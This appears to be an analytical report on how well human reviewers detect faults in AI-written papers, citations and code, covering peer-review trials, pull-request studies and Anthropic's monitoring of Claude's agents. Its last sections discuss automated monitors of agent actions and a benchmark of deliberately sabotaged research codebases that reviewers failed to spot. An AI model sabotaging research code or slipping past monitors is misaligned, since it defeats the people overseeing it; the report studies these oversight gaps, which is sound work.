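The most serious fault was an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, so the network may have memorised many of the answers. The team found this by examining the code. Other faults were visible in the paper itself. One caption misinterpreted a chart, and the text contradicted another chart, in which one model clearly outperformed a rival. The paper also credited a standard type of network, the LSTM, to a 2016 source instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

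The paper was also unclear about where the penalty applied. It applied to the representations of the inputs, but Yamada and colleagues warned that readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states, which carry information from one step to the next. One of the published reviews makes this mistake when describing the method. That reviewer gave the paper its highest score, 7, and was fairly confident in the assessment. The other published reviewer gave a confidence rating of 2, which the form defines as "quite likely" not to have understood central parts of the paper.

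Neither published review mentions the overlap, the caption or the contradicted claim. That is evidence about how much workshop reviewers check, but it doesn't show that they are easier on AI-generated papers, because the trial had no human-written papers with similar faults for comparison.

### A main conference and an AI-only one

ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by the AI system Zochi into its main proceedings in 2025. Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper* reports that the conference had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and that the final score of Zochi's paper put it in the top 8.2%. The main proceedings have a much higher standard than the workshop.

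Zochi also had more human help than The AI Scientist. People at Intology, the company that built it, chose the general research area, made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors. They also checked all the results and code before submission, and the code check could have caught a fault like the overlap in The AI Scientist's paper. They wrote the replies to the reviewers without the system, so the reviewers could not question it about its work.

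Intology calls this the first time an AI system independently passed review at a conference of this rank. Zochi does seem to have done much of the research, but people also contributed to the submission and took responsibility as its authors. Intology submitted only one paper, so the acceptance doesn't show how often Zochi's papers would pass review. The company was also about to release Zochi as a product. Intology does not report whether the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the research.

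Acceptance alone can be weak evidence of quality. Sakana AI describes another group that submitted partly AI-written papers to a short-paper track at ICLR 2025. People wrote the related-work sections and polished the language. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track was meant to be inclusive and accepted the papers anyway.

Some organisers now invite AI-written papers. Agents4Science, which Stanford University and the company Together AI held in 2025, required AI authorship, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). Its AI reviewers ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The organisers explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that the quality of AI research is hard to study because other venues prohibit AI co-authors and researchers often hide how they use AI. A conference like this removes the reason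 to hide AI use, but it can't show whether reviewers at other venues would recognise AI-written papers.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. A reviewer can check for this in seconds by looking up the title, without having to judge the paper's style. An invented reference does not prove that a model wrote the whole paper, since the author may only have asked a model for sources. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, also invent references.

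Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers:

1. They searched two large databases for the title of each reference, and found a match for 95.1%.
2. They used a model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase as hallucinated.

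The last step matters because databases miss some real works. It serves the same purpose as subtracting a detector's false alarms before estimating how many reviews were written by models. The table shows the increase in four collections.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
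| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (mostly published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Hallucinated references began rising most steeply in mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of 2025, the four collections gained 146,932 of them that year. Rates were higher in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of model use, which supports the view that models caused most of the rise.

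Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If four reviewers each did this independently, at least one would find it about a third of the time.

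Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used a different method to check references in PubMed Central papers. They looked up each reference's PubMed identifier, compared the record with the cited title, and searched other databases for titles that did not match. The next table gives their results alongside those of two audits of computing conferences.

| Papers examined | Year | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
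|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| PubMed Central | 2025 | 0.22% (1 in 458) |
| PubMed Central | First seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2025 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS, accepted papers | 2025 | 1.1% |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports the figures for the three language-processing conferences, citing Sakai and colleagues. The NeurIPS figures come from GPTZero, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses its data.

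The two large audits disagree about the scale of the problem. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central over more than three years, but Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in August 2025 alone. The estimates may differ mainly because Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist normally has no identifier, so many invented references may have been in that group. Three reviewers confirmed that about 91% of the references flagged by the Topaz system were fabricated, but the researchers did not measure how many it missed. Their count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if recent papers cite more real works that the databases lack.

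Zhao and colleagues also look only for titles that don't exist, so they miss some hallucinated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) gives an example from computing education with a real title and venue but all the wrong authors. Its manual check found 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

None of these audits covers papers from after early 2026, and the trend may have changed since. In November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If newer tools check their own citations, reviewers will lose one of the few signs of model writing they can verify.

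### How many survive review

Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This suggests that editors and reviewers rarely get such references corrected. The sample contains only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't show how often editors and reviewers reject a paper because of them.

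By August 2025, the hallucination rate in manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references passed moderation. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so most of these rejections were probably for other faults.

The NeurIPS audit found 100 fabricated references in 53 accepted papers. Each paper had three to five reviewers, so at least 159 reviews failed to stop the fabricated references. The audit covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show what share of affected submissions reviewers caught.

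Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the papers with fake references in Topaz and colleagues' audit. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Other papers then cite some of the invented works, which gives those works entries in Google Scholar and makes them harder to expose.

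These results more likely show that few reviewers check references than that reviewers cannot spot an invented one. Software can do much of this checking, but Zhao and colleagues point out a harder problem, in which a paper cites a real source for a claim that the source does not make. A title search would not catch this, because the source exists.

### Pull requests from coding agents

Coding agents now open enough pull requests on GitHub for researchers to compare them with people's. Most of the agent pull requests in these comparisons are openly marked. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), for example, identifies them by the account that opened them, which the reviewer can also see. The comparisons therefore show how reviewers treat work they know an agent produced, but don't test whether reviewers can recognize such work unaided. Some of the pull requests in the "human"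 group may also contain undeclared model-written code.

Projects merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), they found that projects merged fewer of Claude Code's, even when the same developers had submitted both kinds to the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that projects still merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, though a person had to revise nearly half of those first.

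The lower merge rate may partly reflect how projects treat automated accounts. *Merged, Not Measured* cites research from 2021 in which projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Language models were not yet opening pull requests in large numbers at that time. Experiments that assign the author label at random can better separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

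Studies of review effort give mixed results. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge than humans' did. Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference in merge times. Time to merge is a poor measure of effort because a pull request can wait for days before anyone reads it.

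Many agent pull requests get no recorded review. Among projects that merge some work without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the no-review rate for agents' pull requests was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was 8% to 14% for every type of change. The paper suggests that projects skip review when a change seems low-risk. Alternatively, the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before merging it and left no comment. The share of projects that merge every agent pull request without review has been falling.

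### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Maintainers often give no reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejections by hand. Of these, 35.7% showed signs that the code had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that it did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as someone having already made the same change. The remaining 33.1% had no clear reason. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a separate study of 717 closed pull requests that also found no visible reason in 33%.

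*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* concludes that technical failure was not the main cause of rejection. That conclusion depends on how one counts the third of rejections that had no known reason. Technical failures made up 53% of the 236 rejections with a known reason, and some maintainers may have closed pull requests without explanation because the code was bad.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed automated check lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%, which would reduce a 70% chance to about 66%. Rejected pull requests also tended to be larger and to touch more files. A reviewer can find these problems without knowing who wrote the code.

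*Merged, Not Measured* cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. The earliest of these comparisons cover agents from 2025 or before, so today's agents may have better merge rates.

### Maintainers who did not know the source

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came closer to a blind test of complete patches in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to check solutions. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 by people. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

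The projects had originally merged all of the human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that had passed the automated tests. Their objections included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the original problem.

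The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example at anywhere from 62% down to 42%. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because their patches had been reviewed and revised, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

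METR's study doesn't show how well maintainers can identify an agent's work, because METR did not ask them to guess who had written each patch. METR acknowledges that the maintainers might have recognised an agent's style, or remembered a human patch already in their project.

The study does show that a patch's quality is a poor guide to whether an agent or a human wrote it. Without the adjustment, the maintainers rejected about half to two-thirds of the agents' test-passing patches and 32% of the human ones. If agents had written a fifth of all patches, and a maintainer assumed that agents wrote every patch they wanted to reject, only about 30% of those judgements would be correct.

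## Experiments on what reviewers miss and whether an AI label matters

METR's maintainers did not know which patches came from AI agents. Reviewers who do know may judge the same code more harshly. They may also search it more carefully and find more faults. The kernel maintainer who accepted Levin's patch thought he would have done so if he had known. Researchers have tested for harsher judgements by showing people identical work under different labels. They have mostly used separate experiments, with errors planted in papers, to measure how many faults reviewers find.

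### Identical code under different labels

In October and November 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code, which produced 1,788 reviews (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026). Each piece came with a fictional author and a short message describing the change. The message ended with a statement either that AI had helped generate the code or that the author had used no AI. The author's title was either Level 1 Engineer (junior) or Principal Engineer (senior).

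The researchers assigned the labels at random. Every reviewer saw two authors labeled as having used AI, one junior and one senior, and two labeled as not having used it. Since the code never changed, any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the labels.

The engineers could comment on any line. They then rated the code's quality, readability and security, judged how competent and how lazy its author seemed, and gave a hiring recommendation. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of these ratings or on the number of comments. For competence, the estimated effect was a drop of 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.130 would move an average author from the 50th percentile to about the 45th, so even the largest drop in that range is small.

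The seniority label did matter. Reviewers rated authors 0.178 standard deviations more competent when the title was Principal Engineer, which would move an average author to about the 57th percentile. They also rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when its author had the senior title. The label's effect did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

This bias may affect real reviews too. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google found that the odds of meeting strong resistance to a change were about 62% lower for senior engineers than for junior ones. Part of that gap could reflect better code. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias towards the job title could explain roughly a third of the gap. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it compares ratings in an experiment with resistance in real reviews.

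The researchers did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the AI label, and the finding about it would be weaker if many had not. Reviewers who left optional written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases when the label stated that the author had used it and in 7 of 236 cases when it did not, so at least some had read the label. If only 40% read it, the results would be compatible with a penalty of about 0.33 standard deviations among those reviewers, because the other 60% would lower the average effect.

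Asking reviewers what influenced them would not settle this. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every programmer looked at the profile pictures on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so.

### Why other experiments found a penalty

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with a different result. Reviewers all judged identical code, but rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. The researchers reported in Machine Learning Times that 1,026 engineers from one company each judged a piece of Python code, and that they had registered their plan in advance, which Butler and colleagues had not done.

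The reviewers' own use of AI may explain most of the difference. Butler and colleagues report that only 41% of the engineers in the other experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, had adopted AI. Non-adopters imposed a penalty of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants had used AI to generate code.

The Chinese results can be used to estimate the penalty expected at Microsoft. With the Chinese experiment's 41% adoption, the penalties for adopters and non-adopters average 0.41 × 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.46 = 0.28, close to the published overall figure of 0.31. With Microsoft's 97.8% adoption, they average 0.03. That 97.8% includes the 18.1% of engineers who used AI only occasionally, and counting them as non-adopters would raise the expected penalty to 0.11. Butler and colleagues' confidence interval includes both 0.03 and 0.11,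 so the two experiments are consistent if a reviewer's own experience with AI determines the penalty.

However, neither team assigned engineers to use AI. Those who adopted it may have differed from those who didn't in age, role or attitude, and one of these differences could be the real cause. The companies may also differ in how they treat AI use. Making a sceptical reviewer start using AI therefore might not remove the penalty.

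Evidence from outside software suggests that the effect of an AI label might not disappear completely. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, for tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Butler and colleagues add that trust fell even when the AI had only proofread the work, and that the loss was smaller but still present among people who were favourable to technology.

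Schilke and Reimann's results do not contradict those from Microsoft, because trust in a person is a different measure from ratings of code, and being favourable to technology is different from using AI at work every day. But their results make it risky to assume that other reviewers would react as Microsoft's engineers did. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. They also report that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their use of AI. A contributor who expects a penalty for disclosure therefore has a reason to stay silent, but risks a larger penalty if exposed.

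A third experiment provides weaker evidence of bias against machines than people often suggest when they cite it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 60 small pull requests to computer science students lying in a brain scanner. Before each one, the students saw a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its supposed author. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. Different students saw the same change attributed to different authors.

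The students accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept a machine's work. But the gap between the machine and man labels is only 1.7 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with fewer than 600 answers for each label. The acceptance rate for the machine label is four points below the rate for the two human labels combined, a gap on the edge of what chance would produce. The clearest difference is that the students accepted more of the changes labelled as a woman's.

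When asked afterwards, the students acknowledged a bias against machines but not a gender bias. Their answers don't match their decisions well, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask developers how they treat AI-generated code.

| Experiment | Participants | What the label described | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | A person who used AI | None detected |
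| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers at one company | A person who used AI | Competence rated 9% lower |
| Schilke and Reimann | Over 5,000 people in 13 experiments | A person who used AI | Less trust |
| Huang and colleagues | 36 students with usable answers | A machine working alone | Acceptance 1.7 points below men's and 6.3 points below women's |

Butler and colleagues suggest another explanation for the mixed results. The machine in the 2020 experiment was an automated repair tool that worked alone, whereas the Microsoft reviewers saw a human author who had used AI and remained responsible for the code. Reviewers might object to code written by a machine alone but not to code a person wrote with AI.

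This could explain why the results from Microsoft differ from those of Huang and colleagues, but not why they differ from those of Acar and colleagues, whose label also described a person using AI. Schilke and Reimann found the opposite order, with people trusting an AI agent that did a task alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for it. The reviewers' own use of AI is the better-supported explanation for the difference between the two company experiments.

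The Microsoft result is limited evidence about model-written work because its label mentioned only that AI had assisted with the code. An engineer who accepts a colleague's use of AI assistance may react differently when told that a model wrote the whole change and nobody edited it.

### Ratings do not show how many faults reviewers find

The Microsoft experiment cannot show whether an AI label made reviewers more careful, because Butler and colleagues did not report how many bugs the reviewers found. Three of the four pieces of code contained bugs that researchers had planted for earlier code-review studies, four in one piece and two in each of the other two. Ratings are not enough to tell, because a reviewer can give a program the same rating with and without the label, yet find a bug in only one case.

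The number of comments is a poor measure of what reviewers notice. One reviewer may use a single comment to point out a serious bug, while another leaves three about variable names. Some early reviewers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required at least one comment from later participants. That rule applied to 45% of the reviews. The AI label did not change the number of comments, but it may have changed what reviewers commented on.

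*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, suggests that people can check sources more often without changing how much they say they trust an article. It compared articles that had no statement about AI use, a one-line statement or a detailed one. On average, readers checked sources least when there was no statement, more when there was one line and most when the statement was detailed. They gave similar trust scores to articles with a one-line statement and those with none, but the detailed statement lowered trust and subscriptions.

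Microsoft's engineers also saw a one-line statement, so similar ratings do not rule out a change in how they checked the code. The readers in the news study were not professional reviewers, and the study measured only whether they checked a source, which does not show whether they caught errors.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Medical journals have tested how well reviewers find errors by adding errors to a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many each reviewer reports. The reviewers believe that people wrote the paper, so these trials measure how many errors reviewers catch when they don't suspect a model.

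In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, the reports mentioned two of the eight weaknesses. Most of the reviewers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful than usual. One group did not know and received the paper in the ordinary way. Another group reviewed under the same conditions but knew about the study, and the two groups together averaged 1.9.

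A larger trial tested whether training would help. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, the first before any training, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors.

Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a slight effect. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, so a few careless people do not explain the low averages. The number of errors found did vary considerably between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the first paper.

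The most commonly found error was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the supposed study assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Finding a serious error was therefore associated with recommending rejection, although reviewers who had already decided to reject may also have had more reason to write the errors down.

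Two trials in orthopaedic surgery used papers with five subtle errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises one by Emerson and colleagues, with 210 reviewers at two journals. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes the other, by Okike and colleagues, with 119 reviewers at one of those journals. The table gives the results of all four trials.

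| Trial | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418–522 for each paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 418–522 for each paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |
| Emerson and colleagues, positive result | 210 across both versions | 5 subtle | 0.41 | 8% |
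| Emerson and colleagues, no difference | 210 across both versions | 5 subtle | 0.85 | 17% |
| Okike and colleagues | 119 | 5 subtle | Under 1 | Under 20% |

The shares can't be used to rank the reviewers, because the errors differed in difficulty. The surgeons may have scored lower only because the researchers gave them better-hidden errors. In a Retraction Watch interview, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike also suggests that reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues.

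A count of reported errors can also understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found one flaw serious enough to reject a paper has little reason to list eight more. This explanation would not apply to reviewers who recommended accepting a flawed paper, and Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

Having several reviewers for each paper helps. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of finding each major error, together they would miss about 36% of them, or roughly three of the nine. The real figure would probably be higher, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

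Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly help reviewers detect errors. This agrees with the result at the BMJ.

Reviewers in these trials missed most of the errors planted in human-written papers, which offers a rough comparison for the unreported faults in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. The trials don't show how many errors reviewers would find in model-written papers.

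### Checking the code and data behind a paper

Medical reviewers in the planted-error trials had only a manuscript. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) also gave participants the code and data. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published article in economics, political science or psychology and had seven hours to check it.

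The teams had three tasks:

1. They ran the original code to see whether it reproduced selected results.
2. They looked for errors in the code or data.
3. They proposed up to two robustness checks, which are extra calculations that test whether a conclusion depends on a particular choice of method.

The organisers chose articles with coding errors that they had already found but not publicly disclosed. These were real mistakes by the original researchers, such as merging two datasets incorrectly. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims.

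Human-only teams were not allowed to use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were told not to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
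| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams at reproducing results, but found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

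The experiment doesn't show why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much, but the teams that used it more found more errors than those that used it less, although there were too few teams for that comparison to be reliable. In later discussions, members of AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small tasks and kept control of the main ideas. They already knew the study's main results when they said this, so their recollections are weak evidence about the cause.

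The AI-led teams failed mostly by missing errors. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that these teams reported more false errors than the others. A journal that used such a system would therefore have more trouble with undetected mistakes than with false accusations. Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, so automatically reproducing 37% of results could still be useful to journals that can't afford a human check.

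All the teams with AI used ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models of December 2026. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound, and a current agent working directly with the files would probably do much better. It is harder to predict how people would do with a better assistant, because it might find the major errors for them or be so convincing that they check less themselves.

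The researchers did not plant faults to mislead the teams, but deliberate faults are also hard to detect. In a 2026 benchmark of research codebases, neither people assisted by language models (AUROC 0.68) nor the best model (0.77) reliably distinguished sabotaged versions from unsabotaged ones.

### Changing the author and counting the faults

Some experiments have varied what reviewers believed about the author and measured whether they caught faults. The larger ones compared named human authors with anonymous ones. Godlee and colleagues removed the authors' names from the paper for two groups of reviewers, who found an average of 1.7 and 2.1 of the eight weaknesses. Reviewers who could see the names averaged 1.8 and 1.9, so knowing the authors made no noticeable difference to how many they reported.

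Seeing the authors' names may have affected the reviewers' recommendations. Reviewers who could not see the names had half the odds of recommending rejection. For example, if 50% of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, about 33% of the others would have done so. This result is uncertain because the confidence interval reached an odds ratio of 1.0, which would mean no difference.

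Okike and colleagues used more prominent names, attributing an invented paper to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. They randomly assigned reviewers to see the names or not. Of the reviewers who saw them, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who saw the names also rated the methods and most other aspects of the paper about one point out of ten higher.

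Even so, the two groups did not differ in the number of errors they found. The researchers had predicted in the trial's registration, Veeva's *Testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*, that visible names would make reviewers less likely to detect the errors. As in the Microsoft experiment, a sign of high status raised the ratings, but the orthopaedic trial also counted the errors reviewers found.

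The reviewers found so few errors that the names could hardly have lowered the number further. But the trial by Emerson and colleagues shows that a difference can appear even when reviewers find fewer than one error in five. The trial used two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. On average, reviewers found 0.85 errors when the paper reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 when it reported a positive result, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods of the positive version higher, at 8.24 compared with 7.53, although Science News' *Journal bias* confirms that the two methods sections were identical.

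Reviewers may look harder for errors when they doubt a result, or they may write down more errors to justify rejecting a paper they find uninteresting. An AI label could also lead reviewers to report more errors if it made them doubt the results. If it only changed their opinion of the author, the trials with human names suggest that it would affect their ratings more than the errors they found.

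Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, directly tested the effect of a machine label. Ten computer science students each reviewed six bug fixes for a large Java program. For each student, the researchers randomly attributed three fixes to an automated repair tool and three to a human programmer, whatever their real source. The students had up to ten minutes for each fix and could look through the whole codebase. The researchers scored whether each decision to accept or reject a fix was correct.

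The students decided correctly 65% of the time when the label named the machine and 60% of the time when it named the person. They spent almost the same time on both, averaging 348 and 350 seconds. With only about 30 decisions for each label, the true difference in accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 20 percentage points in favour of the human label to 30 in favour of the machine label, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Students could also reject a bad fix for the wrong reason, so a correct decision doesn't show that they found the fault.

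Eye tracking showed that the label did change where the students looked. They spent more time on the automated tests when they thought a machine had written the fix, and more time on the relevant program code when they thought a person had. The extra attention to the tests was reasonable, because repair tools of that period often produced fixes that passed the available tests without solving the underlying problem. But the students did not spend more time overall, so looking longer at the tests left less time for the code. A machine label could therefore help a reviewer find one fault but make them more likely to miss another elsewhere.

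## Supervising AI research that is mostly written by models

An AI label can direct a reviewer's attention only if some of the work doesn't carry it, and most of the code now merged at Anthropic would carry the label. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is cautious because the system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, and some of the remaining lines are generated by other software rather than written by people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that AI generated 50% of Google's new code.

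Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several indicators that other companies could also publish. The table gives the August 2026 figures, taken from a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

| Measure | Figure |
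|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% |
| Work that Claude does with full autonomy | 0% |
| Agents' actions that pass through an automated monitor | 100% |
| Agents' actions that the monitoring system blocks | 0.002% |
| Cases that people review | About 50 a week |

Anthropic uses a judge model for the first three figures, and Park notes that outsiders, or another company's model, would need to validate that judge. The last three figures concern agents' actions on Anthropic's systems, not code review. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used platform alone, so 50 human reviews a week cover very little of what they do. Monitors with full coverage see every action but may not recognise the harmful ones. Outsiders would need the monitors' detection rate on known misbehaviour to judge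 how well they do this.

Drawing on internal data and staff interviews, METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

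Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Human review has not kept up with the code that models write. Anthropic's engineers direct Claude and review its code, and the company calls human code review a new bottleneck. A Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic does not say what share of changes a person reads in full. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both findings could be right if models are taking over some of the review.

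### How much a reviewer learns from authorship

Reviewers who cannot recognise model-written work may not know what to check carefully, which is a reasonable concern for a project that receives a few model-written patches among many human ones. If models write 5% of the patches, learning that a particular patch is model-written conveys −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If models write 90% of the patches, the same discovery conveys −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because the reviewer already expected it.

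When models write most of the changes, learning that a model wrote a particular one barely alters a reviewer's estimate of its risk. If, for example, 2% of model-written changes and 1% of human-written ones contain a serious fault, and models write 90% of the changes, a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a change should estimate a 1.9% chance of a serious fault. Learning that a model wrote it raises the estimate to 2%. At the same fault rates, if models wrote only 5% of the changes, learning this would nearly double the estimate, from 1.05% to 2%.

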